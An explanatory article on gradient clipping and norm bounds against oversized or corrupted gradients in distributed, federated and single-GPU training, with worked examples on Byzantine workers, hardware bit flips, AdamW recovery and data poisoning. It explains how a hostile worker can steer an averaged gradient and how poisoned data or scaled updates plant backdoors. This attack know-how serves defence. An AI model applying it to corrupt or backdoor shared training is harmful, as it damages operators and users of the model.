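# Gradient clipping and norm bounds as defences against large-gradient attacks in distributed and federated training

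## How one large gradient can derail shared training

Gradient clipping limits the length of a gradient, the vector that sets the direction and size of the next step in training a neural network. When a gradient is longer than a chosen limit, clipping shrinks it to the limit and keeps its direction. A norm bound puts the same kind of limit on each participant's contribution when many machines train one model together. Clipping began as a remedy for unstable training on a single machine. In shared training, it can also protect against a participant that sends an enormous gradient, whether out of malice or because of a faulty chip. Clipping takes little computation and is easy to add, but its effectiveness depends on where in the process it happens and on how the limit compares with the size of honest participants' gradients.

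### How many machines train one model

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network does on a set of examples. The gradient gives the slope of the loss for each parameter, which is how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases. Plain gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. Each step is w ← w − ηg, where w is the parameters, g is the gradient and η is the learning rate, a small number that scales the step. In practice g is a noisy estimate because it comes from a random batch of examples.

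Data-parallel training splits this work. Every machine, or worker, holds a copy of the whole model and computes a gradient on its own batch. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe the classic arrangement, in which a central server sends out the current parameters, waits for the workers' gradients, averages them and takes the step:

w ← w − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

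With many workers, the server becomes a bottleneck, so most systems use All-Reduce, as Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022) explain in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*. All-Reduce is a family of protocols in which the machines together compute the same average the server would, and each machine gets a copy.

Federated learning runs the workers on phones or other devices instead of in a data centre, and the owners' data stays on those devices. Communication is then the scarce resource. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, expected upload speeds of a megabyte per second or less, and their algorithm, federated averaging, has each device do more work between messages. In each round, the server sends the model to a random fraction of the devices, called clients. Each client takes a series of gradient steps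 on its own data and returns the resulting model. The server averages the returned models, weighting each by the client's number of examples. If every client took just one step on all its data, this would be ordinary gradient averaging. With more local steps, each client in effect sends the total change in the parameters over its local training, and this update is used like a gradient. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication with federated averaging than with synchronised gradient descent.

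### One worker against the average

Neither procedure checks what a worker sends. Suppose sixteen workers train a model with a single parameter. The honest gradient is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, so an undisturbed step moves the model 0.1 in the right direction. If one worker sends −1000 instead, the average becomes (15 − 1000)/16, or about −61.6, and the step moves the model about 6.2 in the wrong direction, undoing the progress of about sixty undisturbed steps.

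A smaller number would also have worked. Sending −15 would have cancelled the fifteen honest gradients and left the model unchanged, and −31 would have made the average exactly −1, a step of normal size in the wrong direction. Blanchard and colleagues prove the general case. If the server combines gradients by a weighted sum in which every weight is non-zero, one worker that knows the other gradients can make the result equal any vector. It subtracts the other workers' weighted contributions from the vector it wants, divides by its own weight, and sends the result. Adding honest workers only raises the number the attacker has to send, and a large number is as easy to send as a small one. In federated averaging, a client can also gain weight by overstating its number of examples if the server doesn't verify the count.

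Researchers call such a participant a Byzantine worker, a term from distributed computing for a machine that may send anything. Malice is only one possible cause. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) also lists hardware and software malfunctions, along with rented cloud machines whose security nobody can guarantee. Researchers usually assume the worst case in their proofs. For example, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) allows Byzantine machines to know all the data and the algorithm, and to collude.

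### Clipping after the average, and before it

For a threshold τ, clipping replaces a gradient g by

clip(g) = g · min(1, τ/‖g‖)

where ‖g‖ is the norm, the length of g as a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). A gradient no longer than τ passes unchanged. A longer one comes out with length τ and its old direction: with τ = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).

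*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) proposed norm clipping for networks whose loss surfaces have steep walls. The gradient at a wall is huge, so a full step throws the model across the valley and perhaps out of it. A bounded step lands on the smoother ground beside the wall, where training can continue. Clipping is now almost standard in training large language models, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), which compares it to a fuse in an electrical circuit.

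Unlike a blown fuse, which stops all current, clipping lets an oversized gradient through at the maximum permitted length and leaves its direction unchanged. The gradients that Pascanu and colleagues described at steep walls in the loss surface were too long but had a usable direction. An attacker's gradient can also point in the wrong direction, which clipping does not correct.

Most practitioners clip once, after averaging. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, used a threshold of 1.0 on the whole gradient, as is common for language models. In the sixteen-worker example, the same threshold cuts the average from −61.6 to −1, so the model moves 0.1 the wrong way instead of 6.2. That is still a full step in the attacker's direction, and an attacker that repeats the message every round drives the model steadily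 backwards at the speed of normal training.

With more than one parameter, clipping the average can also remove most of the honest workers' contribution. Suppose the attacker's gradient of length 1000 points at right angles to those of the fifteen honest workers. The average then has an honest part of about 0.94 and a hostile part of 62.5. Clipping the average to length 1 shrinks both parts by the same factor, which reduces the honest part to 0.015.

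Clipping each worker's gradient to a maximum norm of τ = 1 before averaging prevents this. The hostile gradient of −1000 becomes −1, the honest gradients stay at 1, and the average is (15 − 1)/16 = 0.875. Training continues in the right direction at seven eighths of its normal speed. With n workers, each can contribute at most τ/n to the average, so if one honest worker turns hostile, the average changes by at most 2τ/n, which here is an eighth. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the same τ/n limit for centred clipping, a variant that clips each worker's distance from a reference point.

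Per-worker clipping gives less protection with each additional attacker. If seven of the sixteen workers send −1000, the average after clipping is (9 − 7)/16 = 0.125, an eighth of normal progress. Training stops with eight attackers and reverses with nine.

| Sixteen workers, learning rate 0.1 | Average, one attacker | Step | Average, seven attackers | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | −61.6 | 6.2 wrong way | −436.9 | 43.7 wrong way |
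| Clip the average to 1 | −1 | 0.1 wrong way | −1 | 0.1 wrong way |
| Clip each worker to 1 | 0.875 | 0.0875 right way | 0.125 | 0.0125 right way |

The last row slightly overstates how well per-worker clipping works, because its threshold equals the size of the honest gradients. If honest gradients have size h ≤ τ and f of n workers send gradients of size τ in the opposite direction, the average is ((n − f)h − fτ)/n, and training moves forwards only while (n − f)h > fτ. With τ = 5 and honest gradients still at 1, two attackers reduce the average to 0.25, and three make it negative. Setting the threshold five times too high therefore reduces the number of attackers this defence can withstand from seven to two.

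Clipping can also be hard to enforce in practice, because someone other than the attacker has to do it. A central server that receives every gradient can do it easily. All-Reduce has no such server, so the protocol itself has to include the check. Some federated systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that hides each client's update from the server. Enforcing a norm bound then requires each client to prove that its hidden update is within the bound. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) described efficient proofs of this kind as ongoing research.

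Clipping can also be applied to the gradient of each training example. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, did this to limit what anyone could learn about a single example from the trained model, and noted that clipping after averaging is usually enough for purposes other than privacy. *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (2026) recommends per-example clipping to handle noise in which very large gradients are common. Neither use protects against a hostile worker, which computes its gradient unobserved and can skip the clipping.

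### What the bound costs

Clipping limits honest steps as well as hostile ones. Yin and colleagues point out that a server that ignores its workers and always outputs zero is perfectly safe from Byzantine failures but useless. Lowering the clipping threshold moves training closer to that extreme.

In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, clipping the averaged gradient to a threshold τ limits each step to a length of ητ, so an attack lasting T steps can move the model by at most Tητ. Each honest step afterwards brings it back by ηh or ητ, whichever is smaller, where h is the norm of the honest gradient. If h is at least τ, undoing T hostile steps of maximum length takes T honest steps, whatever the threshold is. If h is smaller than τ, recovery takes τ/h times as long. For example, with a threshold of 5 and honest gradients of norm 1, each of these hostile steps takes five honest steps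 to undo.

In the unclipped attack, by contrast, the model jumps 6.2 units and, at 0.1 per step, takes about 62 steps to return. If the training run had clipped its average gradient to 1, the model would have jumped only 0.1 units and returned in one step. Clipping shortens recovery here by preventing most of the damage.

Clipping can badly slow a model's recovery from damage that has already happened, and it does not speed recovery up. Honest gradients often grow when the model is far from where it should be. If they have size 5 and the threshold is 1, clipping makes the model correct itself five times more slowly. *Clipped or Unclipped?* (2026) works this out exactly for a bowl-shaped loss in one dimension, where the gradient is proportional to the distance from the bottom. Each unclipped step removes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance, while clipping limits each step to a fixed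 amount until the gradient falls below the threshold.

In such a bowl with curvature 1, the gradient's size equals the distance from the minimum. With the example's numbers, the unclipped attack moves the model from distance 1 to about 7.2. Unclipped descent then shrinks the distance by a tenth at each step and returns the model to distance 1 after 19 steps. Switching clipping on after the jump raises this to 62 steps. From a distance of 100, the return takes 44 steps without clipping and 990 with it. *Clipped or Unclipped?* suggests a large threshold during an initial warm-up, with tight clipping only once the model is near its goal. This is sensible against noise, but it leaves the model exposed to an attacker throughout the warm-up.

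The slow stretch eventually ends. In *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023) proved that for gradient descent with exact gradients, the threshold affects only the higher-order terms of the convergence rate, which fade fastest during training. *Gradient Shaping Beyond Clipping* (2025) calls the threshold a "descent-rate governor", which seems a fair description because it caps the progress any one step can make.

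Noisy gradients are a harder case, because clipping them can change where the model ends up. Suppose nine batches in ten give a gradient of −1 and the tenth gives +14. The true average is +0.5. Clipping each batch's gradient to length 1 changes the average to −0.8, so the model moves the wrong way even without an attacker. Koloskova and colleagues show that under the standard assumption about noise, clipped training may never reach the true optimum, no matter how small its steps are. Shulgin (2026) found in *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* that setting the threshold at any fixed quantile of the gradients' lengths still leaves some of this bias.

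Clipping each worker's gradient separately introduces bias when the workers hold different data. *Clip21* (Khirirat, Horváth and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two honest workers whose gradients point in opposite directions. Suppose the gradients are 30 and −20, so that their average is 5 and the model should move. Clipping each to a norm of 1 gives +1 and −1, which average to zero, so training stops permanently at a point that may be arbitrarily far from the optimum. Clipping after averaging would have reduced the 5 to 1 and kept the model moving. Clipping before averaging therefore works better against an attacker but worse when honest workers disagree, and a server that sees only the gradients may be unable to tell the two cases apart.

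These step counts apply to plain gradient descent on simple surfaces. A real network moved far enough may never return to the same solution, so there would be no recovery time to count. The effect also depends on the optimiser. Adam and similar optimisers, which most developers of language models use, divide each parameter's step by a running measure of its recent gradients, so a huge unclipped gradient can stall training instead of moving the model far away.

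### Replacing the average, and what attackers are after

Another family of defences, robust aggregation, replaces the plain average of the workers' gradients. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the workers' values for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects one worker's whole gradient, the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to its nearest neighbours.

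In the sixteen-worker example, the median does better than clipping. With seven attackers it still returns exactly 1, as does a trimmed mean that drops seven values from each end. Krum's guarantee requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so with sixteen workers it covers at most six attackers. But the example favours these rules, because all its honest gradients are identical and every attacker stands out. Real gradients vary, and an attacker can avoid standing out by staying within their normal range. Yin and colleagues warn that Byzantine machines sending only moderate values are hard to detect and can still do significant harm.

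Konstantinidis and colleagues report a related weakness that researchers found in Krum. A large change to a single parameter can make the model useless while barely altering the length of a vector with millions of entries. Norm bounds share this weakness because they also reduce a whole gradient to one number. Clipping's main advantage is simplicity. It needs one length per worker, while Krum compares every gradient with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the number of workers.

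Sun and colleagues distinguish untargeted attacks, which make the model bad at its main task, from backdoor attacks, which change its behaviour only on inputs the attacker chooses. Their examples of backdoors are an image classifier that labels certain green cars as birds, and a text model that suggests a particular restaurant's name after the words "my favorite restaurant is". A successful backdoor is harder for operators to notice than an untargeted attack, because overall performance does not fall and they usually do not know which inputs to check.

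An attacker can use a large update to plant a backdoor as well as to derail training. The attacker trains a corrupted copy of the model locally, then sends an update scaled up enough to outweigh the other clients' updates and replace the shared model with the copy in a single round. A norm bound prevents this single-round replacement, but the attacker can still send an update of the maximum permitted norm, in the same direction, each time the server picks a client under the attacker's control.

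## Clipping the combined gradient: corrupted gradients from faulty hardware

Developers of language models usually clip the averaged gradient, so most large training runs already have some protection against enormous gradients. In April 2026, Altenbernd and colleagues tested how well clipping works when a computing fault corrupts the gradient. They trained models based on Meta's LLaMA design, with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and deliberately made the processor miscalculate. They clipped gradients at a norm of 1.0.

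The study simulates hardware faults on a single graphics processor (GPU), with no attacker and no other workers whose gradients could dilute a bad one. Its results are still relevant to attacks because clipping treats a large gradient the same way whatever caused it. Gradient norms in these runs were normally around 2, but corrupted ones reached 10¹⁹, far more than an attacker would need to send. An attack would probably do more damage than these faults did, because an attacker can choose a harmful direction to push the model in instead of an arbitrary one.

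### From a flipped bit to a huge gradient

When hardware returns a wrong number without raising an error, engineers call the fault silent data corruption. Ageing components, manufacturing defects and radiation can cause it. Error-correcting memory protects stored data but cannot catch a mistake made during a calculation.

Altenbernd and colleagues flipped one bit in an input to a matrix multiplication, let the instruction run, and then restored the bit. The models computed in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the number's scale) and seven for its digits. Flipping the sign or the digits made no noticeable difference to the loss, but flipping the higher exponent bits did. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) state in *TrainSDC* that turning exponent bit j, counting from zero, from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2 to the power 2ʲ. Several of the experiments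 used bit 6, for which the factor is 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Turning the same bit from 1 to 0 divides by that factor, which does little harm because it only removes one contribution from a sum.

The effect also depends on when the fault occurs. Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the model's predictions and the loss, and a backward pass, which works back through the network to compute the gradient. In the Altenbernd study, only faults in the backward pass produced huge gradients, while faults in the forward pass caused at most brief disturbances.

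Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time in 1% of the training steps of two small language models, and found the forward pass less robust than the backward pass. Forward faults in the queries and keys, the vectors that determine which earlier words the model attends to, barely changed the loss at first but left it furthest from normal at the end. A limit on gradient length is unlikely to catch faults like these.

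### AdamW's two running averages

All the runs used AdamW, a common version of the Adam optimiser. For each parameter, AdamW keeps two running averages and updates them with every new gradient g:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

The first, m, averages the gradient and is often called momentum. The second, v, averages the gradient's square. The parameter moves by −η · m/(√v + ε), where the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. AdamW also corrects both averages early in training and shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, but neither matters here. Because of the division by √v, a parameter with a steady gradient of 0.001 and one with a steady gradient of 1000 both move by about η per step.

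When Altenbernd and colleagues switched clipping off, one corrupted gradient froze the training run. Its square was too large for the computer to represent, so v became infinite and every later update, a finite number divided by infinity, was zero. The run could not recover because each step multiplies v by 0.999, which leaves it infinite. In 32-bit arithmetic, where the largest number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, any gradient entry above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ is enough to cause this.

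Smaller spikes can slow the optimiser for a long time without freezing it. For example, suppose a single parameter's gradient has been 1 for so long that m and v are both 1, with the study's decay rates of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. One unclipped gradient of 1000 arrives, then the gradients return to 1.

| Steps after the spike | m | v | Length of step, in units of η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 1 | 1 | 1 |
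| 0 | 100.9 | 1,001 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 29.2 | 989 | 0.93 |
| 44 | 2.0 | 958 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 906 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 369 | 0.05 |
| 6,900 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.71 |

The parameter moves too far in the direction of the spike for about a dozen steps, then almost stops. The spike's contribution to m falls from 100 to 1 in about 44 steps, but its contribution to v takes about 6,900 steps to fall from 1000 to 1, and until then the large v shrinks every update. In total, the parameter loses over 5,500 normal steps' worth of movement.

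A bigger spike would not move the parameter much further. Patitucci and Mokhtari (2026), in *Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients*, analyse a single spike of this kind and show that Adam's steps stay bounded, however large the spike, as long as β₂ is greater than β₁². For these decay rates, their bound is about 7.3η. A bigger spike would, however, make the slowdown last longer. After a gradient of a million, v would need about 20,700 steps to recover.

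Clipping at 1 removes nearly all of this. The gradient of 1000 enters the averages as 1 and leaves them unchanged. A gradient of −1000 enters as −1 and lowers m to 0.8, which returns to 0.98 after 22 steps. Clipping shortens recovery here from thousands of steps to about two dozen because it limits the spike's effect on the optimiser's averages, although it can slow a model's recovery from damage already done.

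How much clipping helps depends on β₂. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open language models with up to 375 billion parameters, sets β₂ to 0.95. At that setting, an unclipped gradient of 1000 would raise v to about 50,000, but the excess would decay to 1 after about 210 steps. Slow recovery is therefore a much weaker reason to clip. An infinite gradient would still be a problem, because v would stay infinite at any decay rate.

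Clipping protects the model as a whole much better than it protects the parameters hit by a fault, so the single-parameter example also overstates its benefit. Clipping limits the norm of the whole gradient, and in a 60-million-parameter model with a gradient of norm 1, a typical entry is only about 0.00013. If a fault puts nearly all of the gradient's length into one entry, that entry is still about 1 after clipping, roughly 7,700 times its usual size, and its v takes about 11,000 steps to recover. Clipping also shrinks every other entry almost to zero for that step.

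### Training with clipping on

With clipping at 1.0, the same faults no longer stopped the training run, but they caused repeated loss spikes (sudden, temporary increases). Altenbernd and colleagues found that the size of AdamW's updates jumped as soon as a fault began. The loss then rose over the following steps before falling back to slightly above its earlier level.

They measured the damage on the 60-million-parameter model after 1,000 steps, averaging over ten random starting points. They computed the loss on text held out from training.

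| Faults during the 1,000 steps | Final loss |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| One step in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| One step in 100 | 4.33 |
| One step in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |
| One fault at step 500, lasting 1 step | 4.30 |
| The same, lasting 3 steps | 4.31 |
| The same, lasting 5 steps | 4.32 |
| The same, lasting 7 steps | 4.33 |
| The same, lasting 9 steps | 4.35 |

A single corrupted step had no measurable effect 500 steps later, but nine in a row still left the model 0.05 worse. When every gradient was corrupt, the model had no clean steps in which to recover, and clipping did not save it. An attacker who can act at every step also leaves the model no clean steps, so the low end of the range is a poor guide to a persistent attack.

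In longer runs of 10,000 steps, Altenbernd and colleagues injected a fault about once every 100 steps. Each fault lasted between one and five steps and affected one of the two most sensitive parts of the backward pass.

| Final loss after 10,000 steps | 60M | 350M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.26 |
| Faults, with clipping | 3.61 | 3.37 | 3.34 |
| Faults, with clipping and recomputation | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.26 |

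The fault-free runs had reached the losses in the middle row 3,000 to 4,000 steps before the end. With roughly 100 faults, that is an average of 30 to 40 lost steps per fault. A rare fault may well set training back less. One likely reason is that AdamW doesn't have time to recover between frequent faults. With β₂ at 0.999, the 100 steps between faults remove only about a tenth of the excess in v, its running average of squared gradients.

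Real faults are far rarer than the injected ones, which came about every minute and a half on a single GPU for the smallest model. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, by Lei, Zheng and colleagues, reports 18 incidents of silent corruption and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of language-model training. At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have one incident about every eight days, which is consistent with Google's estimate of one every week or two for its Gemini models. A defective chip can produce errors more persistently, though. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) covers 7,664 training runs with permanent GPU faults, in which models withstood infrequent errors but could diverge when errors occurred at moderate rates.

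The timing of a corruption can matter more than its size. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) describes training on machines with real defects. Several fine-tuning runs had loss spikes halfway through but still produced usable models. In one run the spike came near the end, and the finished model scored zero on its test. Another machine kept corrupting gradients without any visible spike in the loss, so an operator watching only the loss would have missed the problem.

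### An infinite norm

Clipping multiplies the gradient by τ/‖g‖. If the norm is infinite, this factor is zero, so every entry of the gradient becomes zero, including the correct ones. Altenbernd and colleagues saw norms jump to infinity in some of their runs. This can happen even when every entry is finite, because computing the norm requires squaring each entry, and the square of a large entry can overflow, as it can with v.

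AdamW then receives a gradient of zero and updates the parameters using momentum alone. In the one-parameter example, m drops to 0.9 and the parameter takes a slightly shorter step in the old direction. This does little harm on one GPU, where only a single batch of data is wasted. But in a data-parallel run, the oversized values from one worker enter the average. The combined norm becomes infinite, and clipping discards every worker's gradient for that step, possibly from thousands of machines. Altenbernd and colleagues point out this danger but did not test it because they had only one GPU.

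If one worker caused this at every step, the model would move about nine more steps' worth of distance and then stop learning. Clipping after averaging would therefore give a hostile worker a simple way to halt the whole run. An infinite entry in the gradient does more damage, because multiplying it by zero gives NaN ("not a number"), which spreads through the optimiser into the parameters. Testing each worker's gradient for overflow before averaging would prevent both failures and take very little computation. A gradient that is very large but does not overflow would still pass the test and outweigh the honest workers' gradients in the average.

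### Recomputing a suspicious step

Since clipping left visible damage, Altenbernd and colleagues added a detector. It tracks R, the typical size of AdamW's updates in whichever group of parameters is moving most, and flags a step when R changes abruptly:

ΔR > μ / (α√ΔG)

Here ΔR is the change in R since the previous step, μ is the average of that change during warm-up, and ΔG is the rise in the gradient norm before clipping. A larger rise in the norm makes the detector more sensitive. The constant α sets its overall sensitivity, and with α at 0.05 the detector raised no false alarms in the fault-free runs. The detector also flags any non-finite norm.

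After flagging a step, the system repeats it with the same data and model. This brought the final losses back to the fault-free values at all three model sizes. Detection lengthened each step by about 1% at most, for example from 11.61 to 11.68 seconds for the largest model. The usual alternative is to go back to a saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint. The *K2-Horizon* developers saved one about every 250 steps, so restarting from even the latest checkpoint could lose about 250 steps of training, while recomputation repeats only one step.

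The test favoured recomputation because Altenbernd and colleagues switched the fault off during the repeat. A permanently defective chip could make the same error again, and they accept that frequent faults would force operators to replace the device. Recomputation is even less effective against a hostile worker, which can send the same gradient twice.

Xia and colleagues reduce the damage earlier, by multiplying the loss by a power of two before the backward pass. This makes all the gradients larger and turns more of their exponent bits from 0 to 1, so a random bit flip tends to shrink a number instead of enlarging it. Together with checks on the forward pass, this added between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time.

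### Loss spikes without hardware faults

Loss spikes are common in large training runs even when the hardware works. *K2-Horizon* describes training a 375-billion-parameter model with gradients clipped at 1.0. Clipping acted on about 1.5% of steps in the first phase of training and 0.5% in the second, but the run still had 376 spikes. The developers went back past the latest checkpoint 40 times, once by 4,217 steps. The gradient norm rose noticeably only in the last ten steps before a spike, so it gave little warning.

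Repeating a step does not always fix a loss spike. In one episode, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. Restarting from a checkpoint 55 steps earlier mostly led to another spike at almost the same step. The model got past that point after engineers went back to step 196,000, but new spikes followed a few hundred steps later. The cause was evidently in the state of the model or the optimiser, or in how that state interacted with the upcoming data, and a short rewind restored the same conditions.

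Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, reached a similar conclusion by experiment. They trained small models with clipping at 1 and high learning rates to provoke spikes. Skipping the batches that set off a spike and restoring the optimiser's earlier state only delayed the next spike. They also studied a slower failure, in which a run appears to train normally for most of its length and then deteriorates permanently. Gradient clipping was on throughout and did not prevent this collapse. Rounding errors in the model's final layer grew rapidly before each collapse, and computing that layer in 32-bit precision prevented it over the lengths they tested.

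Large gradients are rarer in some runs. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), clipping at 1.0 acted on only 0.16% of steps after the warm-up, and never on two steps in a row. A second rule, which skipped five optimiser steps whenever the norm exceeded 5, took effect twice in the whole run. Researchers also disagree about whether brief spikes do lasting harm. *BioMatrix* (2026), which presents a pair of language models for biology, compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike and found no meaningful loss of quality.

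### Resetting the averages

In *SPAM*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that spikes are harmful even when the loss barely moves. In models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters, they found individual gradient entries up to 1,000 times their usual size, and setting such entries to zero improved the trained model. Their remedy, a momentum reset, sets both of the optimiser's running averages back to zero every 500 steps. *SPAM* also clips each entry separately, at about 71 times the square root of its v.

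*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) explains that a reset cuts short the influence of gradients already in the averages, whereas clipping limits what enters them. In the one-parameter example, a reset 500 steps after the unclipped spike would avoid most of the remaining 6,400 slow steps. A reset would also let an optimiser recover from an infinite v, provided the parameters were still sound.

Huang and colleagues compared SPAM with ordinary norm clipping by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. For the 60-million-parameter model, Adam scored 34.09 without clipping, 33.33 with norm clipping and 30.46 with SPAM. At 1 billion parameters, the scores were 16.13, 15.22 and 14.66. However, resets discard useful averages along with the contaminated ones. Resetting more often than every 500 steps made the results worse, as did omitting the 150-step warm-up after each reset, during which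 the learning rate climbs back to normal.

More recent work suggests that the benefit of resets may have less to do with spikes than Huang and colleagues thought. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training*, tested resets with the averages stored at different precisions. Resets lowered the final loss from 3.181 to 3.158 in bfloat16, but raised it slightly in full 32-bit precision, from 3.155 to 3.161. They argue that small changes to a low-precision average are lost in rounding, so the average goes stale until a reset lets it move again. All the *SPAM* experiments used bfloat16.

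The worked example combines the two explanations. After the spike, v is about 1000, and the next normal gradient should lower it by about 1. But bfloat16 has no number between 996 and 1000, so ordinary rounding returns v to 1000 at this and every later step. In full precision the spike's effect on v fades in 6,900 steps, while in bfloat16 it lasts until something resets v. Topollai and Choromanska also tried stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with probabilities set by the distance to each neighbouring number. It recovered nearly all of the lost performance without any resets, with a final loss of 3.156.

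Other designs try to make resets unnecessary by limiting how much each spike can change v. The optimiser in *Training nGPT* (2026) can optionally clip each gradient entry so that its v grows by at most a chosen factor R in one step. With β₂ at 0.999 and R set to 2, for example, an entry could be at most about 32 times √v. In *Reactive Optimizers* (2026), AI agents revise the optimiser during training. One agent traced 17 of the 18 gradient spikes it logged to a single component of an image-generating model, and gave each block of parameters its own threshold based on that block's recent gradients. A spike in that component then no longer shrank the updates to all the others, as it does when one threshold covers the whole gradient.

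Nobody has yet shown that momentum resets protect against hardware faults. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest them as a possible complement to recomputation, but warn that a fault can corrupt gradients across much of the model at once, so resetting momentum for every parameter that shows a spike might mean very frequent resets.

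## Clipping against poisoned training data

An attacker with no access to the training machines may still be able to slip harmful examples into the training data, for instance by posting them where the developer collects it. This is called data poisoning. The trainer computes every gradient honestly, so the attacker can produce a large gradient only through the examples, rather than by setting its values directly. The trainer also does the per-example clipping, so the attacker can't skip it as a hostile worker could.

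### Why poisoned examples have large gradients

An example's gradient is usually large when the model gets that example badly wrong. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, compared the gradients of poisoned and clean examples in centralised training on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale clothing images. They poisoned examples by laying pictures of coats over pictures of dresses and keeping the label "dress". The poisoned gradients were larger than the clean ones and pointed more than 90 degrees away from them. The difference in size was greater when the model had already trained on clean data, because it fitted the clean examples well and their gradients had shrunk.

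A backdoor behaved differently. Hong and colleagues put a white square in the corner of some pictures and labelled them all "coat". The gradients from these pictures also started out large, but they shrank as the model learned to connect the square with the label. By the end of retraining, the backdoor was in place and no large gradients remained to clip.

Hong and colleagues proposed "gradient shaping", meaning any defence that reduces the differences in length and direction between poisoned and clean gradients. They tested it with DP-SGD, a privacy method from Abadi and colleagues that clips each example's gradient and then adds random noise. They also ran DP-SGD without the noise, which shows the effect of clipping alone.

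### One poisoned example, or several

Their main test was a targeted attack, in which the attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular item. The poisoned example looks normal and is correctly labelled, so a person checking the data would probably miss it. The attacker could try up to 100 candidate poisons for each target, and the attack counted as a success if any of them worked.

On Purchase-100, a set of shopping records sorted into 100 types of customer, clipping at a norm of 0.1 cut the attack's success rate from 46.58% to 9.33%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the same threshold cut the success rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost 48% of its accuracy, which would take a classifier from 70% accuracy to about 36%. This is hard to count as a successful defence, because a model that learns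 so little from clean data will also learn little from poisoned data. A setting that included noise did better, with a success rate of 21.21% and a 15% loss of accuracy.

Clipping did much worse when the attacker could add several poisons for the same target. On Purchase-100 the attack then succeeded more than 94% of the time at every threshold. Lowering the threshold from 8 to 0.1 raised the average number of poisons the attacker needed from 1.08 to 5.43. Hong and colleagues explain that a batch can then contain more than one poison, and clipping limits each poison's gradient but not the sum of those gradients.

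Lowering the threshold by a factor of 80 only made the attack need about five times as many poisons, probably because clipping stops changing the balance between clean and poisoned examples once it acts on all of them. In a batch of 100 where every gradient is longer than the threshold, clipping cuts them all to the same length, so each example has a hundredth of the influence. Lowering the threshold further shrinks them all equally, much like lowering the learning rate. Consistent with this, Hong and colleagues found that the number of poisons needed levelled off below a threshold of 0.1, while the loss of accuracy began to grow. Heavy noise brought the attack's success rate down to 7.14%, but the model lost about three quarters of its accuracy.

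Using many poisons also helped attackers who only wanted to make the model worse. Hong and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell dresses from coats, adding four poisons for every ten clean examples. When the poisons were ordinary pictures with the wrong labels, clipping gradients to a norm of 4 reduced the accuracy loss from 2.8% to 1.1%. Clipping did not help against a stronger attack with optimised poisons, and a threshold of 2 increased the accuracy loss from 17.8% to 21.7%. Of that attack's 4,320 poisons, 3,970 were copies of one coat picture. Identical gradients add up fully, while the gradients of varied clean pictures partly cancel, so clipping each one doesn't remove the attacker's advantage. Hong and colleagues call these poisons unrealistic, and a check for duplicates would remove most of them.

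Retraining a large model from scratch is often too expensive, so Hong and colleagues also tested the defence at only one stage of training. Using clipping and a little noise only while updating a finished Purchase-100 model reduced the single-poison success rate from 46.58% to 17.81%. Using them only in the original training, and not during the update, worked about as well, at 16.67%, so some of the protection lasted after clipping had stopped.

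### An attack that avoids large gradients

All these attacks used poisoned data that damaged the model directly. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, studied an attacker who prepares the model before damaging it. They simulated training on a continuous stream of new data, both in online learning, where a service keeps updating its model on fresh examples, and in federated learning.

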